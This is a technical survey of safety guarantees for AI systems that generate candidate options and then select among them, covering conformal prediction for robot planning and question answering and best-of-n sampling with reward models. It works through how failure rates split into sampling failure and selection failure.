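# Safety Guarantees That Assume an Acceptable Option Is Among Those Generated

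## How systems generate options and then select among them

Many AI systems reach a decision in two steps. A model generates a short list of possible actions or answers, and a second procedure then picks from the list. Robot planners work this way, as do chatbots that draft several replies and send the highest-scoring one, and coding agents that write several versions of a fix and keep the one that passes the most tests. Researchers have proved guarantees for several of these designs, for instance that a robot will complete its task in at least 85% of cases. Many of these guarantees hold only if the list contains at least one acceptable item. Some papers state this condition clearly, in others it is hard to find, and a few methods don't need it.

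*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen robot told to put a bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible plans, and a statistical rule decides which to keep. In the published example, one plan uses the plastic bowl, which is the safe choice. The system also includes a fifth entry, "an option not listed here", for cases where none of the four plans is acceptable. Suppose that entry were removed and the model overlooked the plastic bowl, so that all four plans put metal in the microwave. The condition would then fail, and the rule could only choose a plan that would damage the microwave or start a fire, however it was tuned.

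The four plans form a *candidate set*, the finite list of actions or answers that a system generates before selecting. The *selector* is whatever picks from the set: a threshold, a scoring model, a vote, a judge or a person. An *acceptable candidate* is one that meets the task's standard of correctness or safety (statisticians often write "admissible"). A *sampling failure* occurs when the system generates no acceptable candidate, as with the four metal-bowl plans. A *selection failure* occurs when the set contains an acceptable candidate but the selector drops it or passes it over. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two names for failures in question answering. Some selectors also have a *reject option*, a way to refuse the whole set, such as abstaining or calling a person.

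### Four methods

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that replaces a single answer with a set of answers. In its standard form, the task comes with a fixed list of labels, so the system doesn't need to generate options. Before deployment, the user sets a threshold using labelled examples called a *calibration set*. Each example is scored by how poorly its correct label fits the model's predictions. With N examples and a tolerated error rate ε, the threshold is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score. For 400 examples and a 15% error rate, that is the 341st. On a new case, the selector keeps every label that scores at or below the threshold. Free text has no such list, and Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Language Modeling* that no system can run through every possible output. Applications to language therefore sample some outputs first and select from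 those.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model independently generates n responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring response. Because this leaves the generating model's weights unchanged, *RewardBench 2* (2025) treats the procedure as a way to use more computation when running the model rather than as a form of training.

A reward model estimates how good a response is. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes it as either mapping a prompt x and a response y to a real number r(x, y) or ranking a list of responses. The reward model only scores or ranks candidates that another model generated, so if every candidate is bad, the one it puts first is bad too.

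*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements before a human judge decides who has won. The two opening answers are the candidate set, and the judge selects from it. The rules let both agents give the same answer, so the set may have only one member.

### How the two failures add up

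Write A for the event that the candidate set contains an acceptable candidate, and F for the event that the system ends up without one, whether because it returned a bad answer or because everything it kept was bad. By the law of total probability,

P(F) = P(F | not A) × P(not A) + P(F | A) × P(A).

A selector cannot return something that is not in the set, so P(F | not A) = 1. This leaves

**P(failure) = P(sampling failure) + P(selection failure given an acceptable candidate) × P(acceptable candidate exists).**

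Hu and colleagues build their method on this equation. It implies that the total failure rate can't be lower than the rate of sampling failure, however accurate the selector is, or higher than the sum of the two failure rates. A researcher who can bound each rate separately can therefore bound the total. A refusal counts as a failure here because it leaves the task undone.

Suppose each sample has a 0.5 chance of being acceptable on the 90% of prompts that are easy and a 0.001 chance on the 10% that are hard, and that samples are independent. If a system draws twenty samples, the chance that none is acceptable is about one in a million on an easy prompt and 0.999²⁰, or 98%, on a hard one. Over all prompts, the chance is 0.9 × 0.5²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.999²⁰, or about 9.8%. If the selector also picks an unacceptable sample 5% of the time when an acceptable one is available, the total failure rate is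 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.902, or about 14%.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts with no acceptable candidate | Total failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.8% | 17.1% |
| 20 | 9.8% | 14.3% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | under 0.001% | 5.0% |

Going from 20 samples to 100 lowers the failure rate by less than one percentage point, because easy prompts almost always have an acceptable candidate by 20 samples and hard ones rarely have one even at 100. The average hides this difference. A sample drawn for a random prompt is acceptable 45% of the time, and if every prompt had that same chance, all 20 samples would be unacceptable only about six times in a million. Improving the selector also has limited effect, because it cannot help when no candidate is acceptable. To bring total failure at 20 samples down to 10%, the selector could err on only 0.2% of the prompts where it had an acceptable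 candidate.

The total failure rate of 14% averages over easy prompts, where the rate is 5%, and hard prompts, where it is 98%. Most of these methods offer a *marginal guarantee*, which is a promise about the average over all cases and not about any one case or kind of case. A promise of "at most 15% failure" would therefore be true here but of little use to someone whose prompts are all hard.

The table holds the selector's error at 5% throughout, which is optimistic because a longer list gives an imperfect selector more bad candidates it could wrongly choose. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n sampling with a flawed reward model can get worse once n passes a certain point.

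### Correct and safe

Whether a candidate set contains an acceptable candidate depends on what the task counts as acceptable. Add "do nothing" to the four metal-bowl plans and the set has a safe member, but it still has no correct one, since the food stays cold. A designer who always appends "do nothing" can therefore remove sampling failure with respect to safety, at least where standing still is harmless, and leave sampling failure with respect to correctness exactly where it was. (Standing still is not always harmless: a car that halts in a motorway lane has made things worse.)

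Guarantees often don't distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones. Ren and colleagues prove a lower bound on the rate at which the robot completes its task. If the selection rule keeps several plans and none is right, the person supervising halts the robot, which is safe. If the rule keeps only one plan and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking. The completion rate counts both outcomes equally as failures, although only the second can cause harm, such as a kitchen fire.

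Even when an acceptable answer only has to be correct, how often a model fails to generate one depends a good deal on how correctness is judged. Hu and colleagues sampled twenty answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They counted an answer as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. None of the twenty answers was correct for 0.44% of questions at a similarity threshold of 0.5, and for 7.57% at a threshold of 0.7.

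### Three senses of "coverage"

The literature uses "coverage" for three different quantities. One is *candidate coverage*, the probability that the candidate set contains at least one acceptable option. It equals one minus the sampling failure rate, so it is 90.2% in the worked example with twenty samples.

*Conformal coverage* is the probability that a conformal prediction set contains the right label, or an acceptable one. If the proof assumes that an acceptable candidate was generated, this probability applies only to the selection step. In the example, 90.2% of the candidate sets contain an acceptable answer, so a selector with 95% coverage under that assumption gives the user an acceptable answer 0.902 × 0.95 = 85.7% of the time.

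The *coverage coefficient* measures how little probability the generating model gives to good responses, so a larger value is worse. Huang and colleagues define it relative to a better policy. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the generating model gives response y to prompt x, and q(y | x) the probability under the better policy. The coefficient is the average of q(y | x) / p(y | x) over responses drawn from q. In a simple case, the better policy gives only acceptable responses, in the same proportions as the generating model does. If the generating model's total chance of an acceptable response is a, then q(y | x) = p(y | x) / a for each acceptable response, and the coefficient is 1/a. In the example, the coefficient is 2 on the easy prompts and 1,000 on the hard ones. Unlike candidate coverage, it does not change with the number of samples.

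### Conditions stated, hidden and removed

A condition is *stated* if it appears among the assumptions of a guarantee, where a reader can find it and ask whether it is true. Hu and colleagues say that two earlier conformal methods for question answering, ConU and TRON, assume that every sampled set contains an admissible answer. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) makes the same criticism of a wider group of methods, arguing that a finite number of samples from an unbounded space of texts may contain nothing admissible.

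The assumption is *hidden* if it enters through the preparation of the data. Some researchers discard the calibration questions on which the model produced no acceptable answer. The threshold and the guarantee then reflect only the remaining questions, though the theorem may look the same. This would remove about 39 of 400 calibration prompts like those in the worked example, nearly all of them hard. Benchmarks can have the same effect. Each test item in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, has one preferred response and three rejected ones, and the reward model passes the best-of-n test if it ranks the preferred one first. Because every item includes a good response, a high score is evidence about selection failure but not about sampling failure.

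The assumption is *removed* if the guarantee holds whether or not the set contains an acceptable candidate. The procedure of Quach and colleagues draws responses one at a time until a confidence score passes a calibrated level. During calibration, a question counts as an error if the final set contains no acceptable response. If no choice of thresholds can be shown to meet the user's error target, the procedure can reject the task. With a cap of twenty samples and prompts like those above, a 5% target should lead to rejection. Hu and colleagues also keep the failed calibration questions, and they add a bound on sampling failure to their bound on selection failure.

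An easier way to remove the condition is to add a catch-all label that means "the answer is missing". *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) tests rules of this kind and reports that the label enlarges the space of outputs without making correct answers more frequent. At a fixed number of samples, calibration attached the label to every set in 24 of 29 experimental settings. A set that always includes the label is seldom wrong, but users cannot tell from it which prompts have a missing answer.

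### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have argued over the same condition for decades. Inference to the best explanation is the rule that one should believe the available hypothesis that best explains the evidence. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected that people using this rule choose only among hypotheses somebody has already proposed, so "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the best hypothesis in a set is more likely true than not, a person must already believe that the truth is more likely inside the set than outside it. Comparing the hypotheses with one another cannot establish this, and neither can being forced to choose. In van Fraassen's example, a princess must open one of several doors, and there may be a tiger behind every one of them. Her choice of a door doesn't show that she expects to find freedom behind it.

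Peter Lipton suggested adding the hypothesis that all the others on the list are false, which guarantees that the list contains a true hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), this added hypothesis predicts almost nothing and so will rank low as an explanation, if it ranks at all. Jonah Schupbach defended the rule by arguing that a form of inference is not to blame for the false hypotheses that people feed into it. In the terms used here, the fault then lies in sampling rather than in the selector. This defence seems right about the selector but seems not to help anyone relying on the result. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* argues that neither Lipton's direct replies nor Schupbach's undermine the objection.

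Revising the rule looks more promising. Lipton and Alan Musgrave proposed that the best explanation must also be good enough in absolute terms, although philosophers still lack a criterion for "good enough". The equivalent for an AI system is a selector that rejects every candidate when even the top score is too low, which requires a score that is meaningful on its own and not only for comparing candidates. Davey (2024) argues in *There Are No Bad Lots* that, before comparing explanations, a person must form certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available ones. For a system that samples its options, that would mean having evidence about how well the samples cover the available options before trusting the selector's choice.

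## What the proofs for conformal planning and question answering assume

### The proof for a fixed list of labels

Split conformal prediction, the standard form of the technique, has a short proof. Suppose a task has a fixed list of labels Y, such as the options on a multiple-choice test, and the user has N calibration examples and one new input whose correct label is unknown. The proof assumes that these N + 1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this. A label's score again measures how badly it fits the input, for instance one minus the model's confidence in it. The threshold q is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, and the prediction set contains every label in Y that scores at most q. If k is greater than N, q is infinite.

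By exchangeability, the score of the right label for the new input is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 places when all N + 1 scores are sorted. It is therefore among the k smallest, and so no greater than q, with probability k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. (Ties can only raise the probability.) This argument holds regardless of the model's quality, though a bad model leads to a high threshold and large sets.

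The proof needs one more step, from "the right label scores at most q" to "the right label is in the prediction set". This step is valid only if Y contains the right label, because the system builds the set by going through Y and cannot add a label that is missing from it, however well that label would have scored. A multiple-choice test includes the right answer by design, but a list of plans that a language model has just written may not include the right plan.

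The difference also matters when the threshold is infinite. The system then returns every label on a fixed list, which is useless but does include the correct one. If the list consists of samples, the system returns all of them, and they may all be wrong.

### KnowNo and option E

KnowNo, the kitchen-robot system that Ren and colleagues published in 2023, was the first to apply conformal prediction to planning with language models. KnowNo first prompts the model with a few example scenes to generate four plans. It then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. Next, it prompts the model to choose the correct option and uses the model's probabilities for the five option letters as confidence scores. The robot asks a person for help unless the prediction set contains a single option.

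After the model writes four plans for each of 400 calibration scenarios, a person marks the right one, or marks a fifth option, E, if none is right. One of the five options is therefore always true, so the last step of the proof holds however bad the four plans are. E is an example of Lipton's catch-all hypothesis and has the same weakness, since it is true when the other options are false but doesn't tell the robot what to do.

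When E is correct and is in the prediction set, Ren and colleagues have the human supply the action that the robot failed to list. Their theorem derives a task completion rate from conformal coverage only by assuming that human help is accurate. Choosing from a list requires the person to recognise a good plan, whereas E requires them to notice that every listed plan is wrong, think of a better one and express it in a form the robot can execute.

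E also enters the set only if the model gives it enough confidence. Suppose all four plans put metal in the microwave, and the model gives one of them a confidence of 0.9 and E only 0.02. If the threshold is 0.1, the set contains only that plan, and the robot carries it out without asking. A model that failed to account for the plastic bowl when it wrote the plans must now account for it when it chooses among them. Calibration can compensate on average by lowering the confidence an option needs, but this enlarges the sets and makes the robot ask more often. GPT-3.5 was biased toward the letters D and E over A and B, and KnowNo still reached 87% plan success with it against a target of 85%. However, it needed help in 86% of trials, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

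The published algorithm executes the option in any one-option set, but if that option is E, the robot has nothing to execute. An engineer would presumably treat this case as a request for help, but Ren and colleagues don't say so.

Tasks with several steps rely more on E, the "option not listed here". Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by the lowest confidence that the model gives to the right option at any step, and they use one threshold throughout, so a single step can spoil the plan. If the model omits the right action in 3% of steps, independently, a ten-step task has a 26% chance of at least one omission. At each omission, the model must give E enough confidence to pass the threshold, and the person asked for help must be able to supply the right action.

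### Success rates on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. "Plan success" in the table means the system settled on correct plans, with human help when it asked. "Task success" means the robot also carried them out.

| Setting | Target | Plan success | Task success | Trials with human help | Plan success without help |
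|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 92% | 0.41 |
| Kitchen, one step | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 67% | 0.62 |

Plan success met the target in both settings, but task success fell short in both. The proof assumes that the robot can execute any plan it selects, and the gaps come from execution failures. In the sorting experiment, the difference between plan success (0.76) and task success (0.74) is one trial out of 50, and the arm failed to pick up an object once. In the kitchen, the low-level controller worked about 86% of the time. Multiplying that by the plan success rate of 0.87 gives 0.75, close to the observed task success rate of 0.76. The "task completion rate of at least 85%" therefore applied only to plans, and the robot completed about three-quarters of its tasks.

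Fifty trials are also too few to test a guarantee closely, because at a true rate of 75%, chance alone would move the result by about six percentage points in either direction. The help rates matter more for the question of missing options, since they show that success depended on both the robot and the person. Neither set of results separates scenarios in which the model wrote the right plan from those in which only E was correct, so a reader cannot tell how often the person had to invent the plan.

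In the basic proof, the probability k/(N + 1) averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, but a robot's owner has only one calibration set. Ren and colleagues therefore choose a stricter threshold, so that the owner's calibration set has a 99% probability of achieving the guaranteed rate. For 400 scenarios and a 15% error rate, they calibrate for an error rate of about 11%, using the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. The owner can then rely on one calibration set for many new tasks, though the guarantee still applies only to the average over those tasks.

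### How missing options can use up the permitted error

If the model fails to write the right plan in 10% of scenarios and the user permits a 10% error rate, the robot can err in all of those scenarios and still meet the guarantee, but only if it succeeds in all the others.

Calibration does not always prevent this. With 400 scenarios and a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 361st smallest score. Suppose E is the right label in 39 scenarios and the model gives it almost no confidence in any of them. Those scenarios have the 39 largest scores, so the threshold comes from a scenario in which the right plan was on the list. E is then missing from the sets where it is needed. The robot gets the remaining scenarios right by keeping large sets and asking for help often, so it may look cautious. In the scenarios that need E, it either offers the person only wrong plans, and the person halts it,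 or carries out a wrong plan without asking.

More generally, if a fraction m of scenarios lack the right plan and the permitted error rate is ε, the guarantee allows a failure rate of up to ε/m within that group, or 100% if ε is larger than m. At m = 10%, a permitted error of 5% still allows the robot to fail in half of these scenarios. To limit failures within the group to 10%, the user would have to set ε at 1%, which would make the sets larger. Quach and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their own method, that the guarantee need not hold for a particular type of input. Scenarios with missing options are one such type, and users would especially want them covered because a model seems most likely to overlook the right plan when a situation is unfamiliar.

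### Planners with a fixed list of skills

Some later planners avoid the problem by returning to a fixed list. *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) describes S-ATLAS, a planner for teams of household robots. Its designers list every decision a robot can make by combining skills such as "go to" and "grab" with the objects in the room, which gives 28 decisions in their experiments. The robots take turns, and at each turn a language model scores all 28 decisions given what the other robots have chosen. If the prediction set contains more than one decision, the robots can try again in a different order before asking a person.

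Because the model only scores a list that people wrote, it cannot leave an option out. The condition is now part of the problem statement, which assumes that every mission is feasible with the listed skills, that the robots know where everything is and that skills never fail. Engineers can check a list of 28 decisions before deployment, but not plans that a model has yet to write. In 110 simulated missions with GPT-3.5, the planner succeeded 94.6% of the time against a target of 90%, asking for help with 4.4% of decisions. Against a target of 95%, it succeeded 96.6% of the time and asked for help with 8.1% of decisions.

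In the same study, Wang and colleagues tried KnowNo's approach on robot teams. They asked GPT-3.5 to write four options at each step, each specifying an action for every robot. At least one option was valid in 95% of steps with one robot, 85% with two, 48% with three and 20% with ten. Asking for more options hardly helped. With three robots, six options included a valid one in 52% of steps, and eight or ten options did so in 48%. With 28 decisions per robot, three robots have 21,952 joint actions and ten have about 300 trillion, so four options cover very few of them. With ten robots, E would be correct in four steps out of five, and the person would have to write most of the plan. Newer models than GPT-3.5 would probably do better at each team size, but the number of joint actions grows just as fast whichever model is used.

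Complete lists can also be long, and Wang and colleagues observed that longer lists tend to lead to more requests for help. For two robots, they compared S-ATLAS with a planner that scored all 784 joint actions at once. Using the small open model Llama 3 8B and a 90% target, the joint planner had a help rate of 30% and took 24 minutes to produce a plan, compared with 8% and 4 minutes for S-ATLAS. S-ATLAS keeps its list both short and complete by splitting a large choice into many smaller ones.

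*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller prediction sets. The robot moves through a simulated grid world with six possible actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. Fine-tuning adds a penalty whenever the prediction set contains both the right action and the strongest wrong one. Before fine-tuning, Gemma3-1B was confidently wrong so often that every prediction set contained all six actions, so coverage and the help rate were both 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the help rate to 12.7% of steps, and fine-tuning with the penalty cut it to 9.7%. Coverage was 98.7% in both cases, against a target of 95%.

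The untrained model shows why a fixed list is safer. At worst, the robot gives the person all six actions, including the right one, whereas with four generated plans, a bad model can produce a short list of wrong answers. The fixed list is safer only when it fits the tasks. Six actions suffice in the grid world because its designers built the missions around them. A household robot facing a grease fire may have no suitable skill, and then the right label is missing from Y, just as it would be if a language model had failed to generate it.

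### Assuming a correct sample

Methods for open-ended questions cannot fall back on a fixed list of answers. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers to each question and groups those with the same meaning. It treats an answer as more uncertain if few samples share its meaning and if it differs from the other groups. A calibration question's score is the uncertainty of its correct sample. If several samples are correct, the method uses the one most similar to the reference answer. If none is correct, the question has no score.

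ConU therefore requires at least one correct sample for each calibration question, and its proof assumes the same of each new question. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that nobody can enumerate everything a model might write, so the samples have to stand in for the full range of outputs. The last step of the conformal proof depends on this assumption, because it needs the right answer to be among the samples. The guarantee covers only the selection step, so the coverage rate over all questions may be as low as c(1 − α), where c is the candidate coverage and α the tolerated error rate.

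Wang and colleagues report that their sets met the coverage targets with seven models on four datasets, two of them medical. This result supports the overall rate only if the test questions include those for which the model generated no correct sample. If a researcher removes these questions from both the calibration and test data, every experiment will show the stated 90%, whatever the model's candidate coverage.

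In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) keep the failed calibration questions and give them an infinite score. They object to filtering because it changes the distribution of the calibration data, which can be especially harmful when the calibration questions come from one subject and the new ones from another. Keeping the failures makes them visible, but the formal guarantee no longer applies once the subject changes.

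### An example with 400 calibration questions

Suppose a researcher has 400 calibration questions, the model generates no acceptable answer to 40 of them, and the target is 90% coverage.

If the researcher discards the 40, then 360 scores remain, and the threshold is the 325th smallest, because ⌈361 × 0.9⌉ = 325. For questions with an acceptable sample, the prediction set contains an acceptable answer with probability 325/361, or just over 90%. If one new question in ten also lacks an acceptable sample, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or about 81%. A user who was told 90% therefore gets no acceptable answer on about 19 questions in 100. In ten of those the model never generated an acceptable answer, and in the other nine the threshold removed it.

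If the researcher keeps the 40 with infinite scores, the threshold is the 361st smallest score, since ⌈401 × 0.9⌉ = 361. Only 360 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite and the selector keeps every sample. The set still contains no acceptable answer for questions with no acceptable sample. The method has no useful threshold at 90%, which accurately reflects what the model can do with this number of samples.

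| Target coverage | Overall coverage if the 40 are discarded | Rank needed if the 40 are kept | Result if the 40 are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 321 | Finite threshold, 80% overall |
| 85% | 77% | 341 | Finite threshold, 85% overall |
| 90% | 81% | 361 | No finite threshold |
| 95% | 86% | 381 | No finite threshold |

At the 80% and 85% targets, the selector makes up for questions with no acceptable answer by filtering less strictly on the others. To reach 85% overall, it must keep an acceptable answer for about 94% of the questions that have one. Above a certain target, even keeping every answer is not enough. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) state in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* that any generative model has a minimum achievable error rate for any finite number of samples. A system can go below that rate only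 by sometimes returning the entire space of possible outputs, which in practice means abstaining.

The published formulas for this floor are slightly off at the boundary. Wang and colleagues (2026) put it at the number of failed calibration questions divided by N + 1. Here that is 40/401, just under 10%, so a 10% error rate would seem achievable. The ranking rule requires 41/401, or 10.2%, because the new question also takes a place in the ordering. With hundreds of calibration examples, this correction matters only when the target is very close to the floor. The condition that Shahrokhi and colleagues print for an infinite threshold looks like a slip, because it would require more than 361 failed questions in this example, when 40 are enough.

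The main contribution of Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper is a score based on the model's internal layers instead of its final output. Such a score can make the prediction sets smaller by ranking good answers above bad ones more reliably, but it cannot reduce how often the samples contain no acceptable answer. Reducing that requires more samples, a better model or a looser standard of what is acceptable.

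Adding an option E would give the 40 questions finite scores, so a finite threshold would exist at 90%. If the model has little confidence in E, the 40 scores for E are the highest, and the threshold, which is the 361st score, is the lowest of them. This threshold is so lenient that most prediction sets may include E and many wrong answers.

### Calibrating when to stop sampling

Quach and colleagues calibrate the whole sampling procedure. Their method, Conformal Language Modeling, has one threshold for when to stop sampling and two for rejecting a new sample, either because it is too similar to an earlier one or because its estimated quality is too low. If the chance p of an acceptable sample were known and samples were independent, drawing ⌈log ε / log(1 − p)⌉ samples would keep the error rate at or below ε. For a 5% error rate, that is 5 samples when p is 0.5 and 2,995 when p is 0.001.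 In practice p is unknown and varies between prompts, so the method has to rely on confidence scores and test them against calibration data.

To do this, Quach and colleagues list many combinations of the three thresholds. For each combination, they count the calibration prompts on which the procedure fails and test the hypothesis that the true failure rate is above ε. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most that many failures if the rate were exactly ε. A correction for testing many combinations keeps the chance of approving any whose true failure rate is above ε below a chosen level, 5% in their experiments. From the approved combinations, they pick the one with the best balance of small sets and few wasted samples. If they can approve none, the method returns a null result and declines the task.

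In the example with 400 questions, even the most generous rule, which keeps all the samples, fails 40 times. If the true failure rate were 10%, 40 or fewer failures would occur about 54% of the time, so the test cannot rule that rate out. The test could approve a 10% error rate only if there were 29 or fewer failures. With 40, the lowest error rate a single test could approve is about 13%. The method is stricter than the ranking rule because it requires 95% confidence for this particular calibration set, while the ranking rule's guarantee holds only on average over many such sets.

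Quach and colleagues say their method is useful only if the model can write a good response and gives good responses enough probability for one to appear often enough within the sampling limit. ConU's proof relies on an assumption of this kind, but here the guarantee remains valid if the model doesn't meet these conditions, and the method returns the null result more often. The lowest target error rate the method can meet is the rate at which the model produces nothing acceptable within the limit, which was 20 samples in their experiments. On chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate stayed within the target wherever the method found valid thresholds.

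The definition of "acceptable" also affects the floor. For the X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues accepted a generated report only if an automatic labeller assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. They prove that the guarantee stays valid when the calibration test is stricter than the real standard, since anything that passes the stricter test is also acceptable. But a stricter test also raises the floor and makes a null result more likely.

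### Abstaining on individual questions

Conformal Language Modeling either accepts the whole task or rejects it. Shahrokhi and colleagues measured the effect of this on the competition problems in MATH. GPT-4o-mini produced a correct answer within 25 samples on about 85% of the problems, so the lowest achievable error was about 15%. Conformal Language Modeling abstained on everything until the permitted error reached 20%, and it did not answer consistently until 25%. This gap exists partly because its quality filters sometimes remove correct answers.

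Their alternative, Generative Prediction Sets, decides separately for each question whether to abstain and how many samples to draw. A small predictor estimates from the prompt how many samples the model will need to produce an acceptable one. For each calibration question, the user records the number the model needed, or 26 if none of the 25 samples was acceptable. Conformal prediction then adds a margin to the estimates so that they are high enough for the target share of questions. If the estimate plus the margin exceeds 25 for a new question, the system abstains. Otherwise it draws that many samples and returns them.

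How well this works depends on the predictor. In the example with 400 questions, suppose the sampling limit is 25 and the predictor estimates one sample for every question. The 40 failed questions each exceed their estimate by 25. At a 90% target, the threshold again falls at rank 361, which is among those 40, so the margin is 25 and the system abstains on every new question. If the predictor could identify the 40 hard questions in advance, the margin would be small, and the system could abstain on questions like those and answer the rest.

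An abstention counts as a success under this method's guarantee, because the proof defines abstaining as returning the entire space of possible outputs, which contains an acceptable answer if there is one. A system that abstained on every question would therefore meet any target. Shahrokhi and colleagues also report a more informative figure, the share of all questions for which the system returns a finite set containing an acceptable answer. At a permitted error of about 10%, the better version of their method kept this share at 45% or more on MATH, on grade-school mathematics problems and on TriviaQA. A user promised 90% coverage could therefore receive an acceptable answer to fewer than half of the questions, mostly because the system abstained.

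## What the proofs for best-of-n sampling and reward ranking assume

Conformal methods guarantee that a set of answers contains a right one. The proofs for best-of-n sampling instead compare the single response that the system returns with the responses of some better policy. The requirement that the candidate set contain an acceptable response enters these proofs through the coverage coefficient, not as an explicit assumption. This coefficient can be so large that the proofs no longer guarantee anything useful.

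### The algorithm and its regret

Best-of-n sampling returns whichever of n responses the reward model scores highest. Each response also has a true reward, which the designer cannot observe. *Regret* is the average true reward of the better policy that the system is compared with, minus the average true reward of what the system returns. Suppose acceptable responses, such as correct proofs, have a true reward of 1 and all others have 0. If the better policy gives only acceptable responses, a regret of 0.05 means that the system returns an unacceptable response 5% of the time. But if that policy gives acceptable responses only 60% of the time, a system with zero regret still returns an unacceptable response 40% of the time.

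The coverage coefficient, C, is the average of q(y | x) / p(y | x) over responses drawn from the better policy q, where p is the generating model. In the simple case described earlier, C is 100 if 1% of p's responses are acceptable. C is larger when the comparison is more demanding. For example, if q always produces the single best response, and p produces that response once in a million samples, C is a million. If q sometimes produces a response that p never produces, C is infinite.

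Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error, e², which is the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over the generating model's responses.

### A limit that more samples cannot remove

They prove a limit on every algorithm that works by drawing responses and scoring them, however many it draws. For any such algorithm and any C of at least 16 that the generating model allows, there is some combination of true reward, reward model and better policy, with a coefficient no larger than C, for which

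**regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × e²).**

For example, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, which looks very good on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is ¼ × √0.04 = 0.05 when C = 100 and ¼ × √4 = 0.5 when C = 10,000.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the reward model gives every response the same score, and divide the possible responses into 100 groups that the generating model is equally likely to produce. Whatever the algorithm does, at least one group supplies its response no more than 1% of the time. Now let the true reward be 0.2 higher in that group than elsewhere. The scores are wrong by 0.2 on 1% of responses, so the mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004. A policy that answers only from that group has C = 100, and the algorithm's average true reward is lower than the policy's by at least 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.2.

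With 10,000 groups, the good group can be worth a full point more than the others. The reward model is then completely wrong about every good response, yet its mean squared error is only 0.0001, and the regret is almost 1. (The published proof adjusts the true reward response by response and puts no upper limit on it, so its own instance may not fit a scale from 0 to 1. The simplified one does.)

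The limit arises because e² weights each response by how often the generating model writes it. When good responses are rare, a reward model can misjudge all of them and still have a low average error. Sampling failure is not the cause, since an algorithm with unlimited samples would draw plenty of good responses. Poor coverage therefore also makes selection failure more likely. But the limit describes a worst case, and a reward model that happens to score rare good responses accurately will do much better.

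### A perfect reward model still needs enough samples

If the reward model makes no errors, e² is zero and the limit above disappears. Coverage then determines how many samples the system needs. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove this with a simple example. The generating model produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only those in the top 1/M of the range are good. The reward model correctly gives 1 to good responses and 0 to the rest.

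The chance that none of n samples is good is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. With M = 1,000 and n = 100, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In those runs, the perfect reward model gives every candidate a score of 0, and the system returns one of them anyway. With 1,000 samples, 37% of runs still have no good response. Lowering that share to 10% takes about 2,300 samples, and lowering it to 1% takes about 4,600. The number needed is roughly M times the natural logarithm of one over the tolerated failure rate.

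The proof covers any algorithm that must return one of its samples, so a better selection rule would not help. It does not cover a system that revises its drafts or changes the prompt after a failure, because that system no longer draws from the same distribution.

### Why drawing more samples can also do harm

Increasing n solves this problem if the reward model is perfect. If it is imperfect, a larger n also gives the system more chances to draw a bad response that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues bound this effect. Best-of-n sampling can only return a response it has drawn, so it returns any given response at most n times as often as the generating model would write it. An error that is rare among ordinary samples can therefore become up to n times as common among returned responses, and the average error on the returned response is at most √(n × e²).

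Their upper bound on regret adds this to a term for sampling failure. The bound is tightest when no response is more than C times as likely under the better policy as under the generating model. In that case, with rewards from 0 to 1 and constant factors omitted, it is exp(−n/C) + √(n × e²). The table gives values for C = 100 and e² = 0.0004.

| Samples | Term for missing good responses | Term for reward-model errors | Sum |
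|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2,500 | under 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

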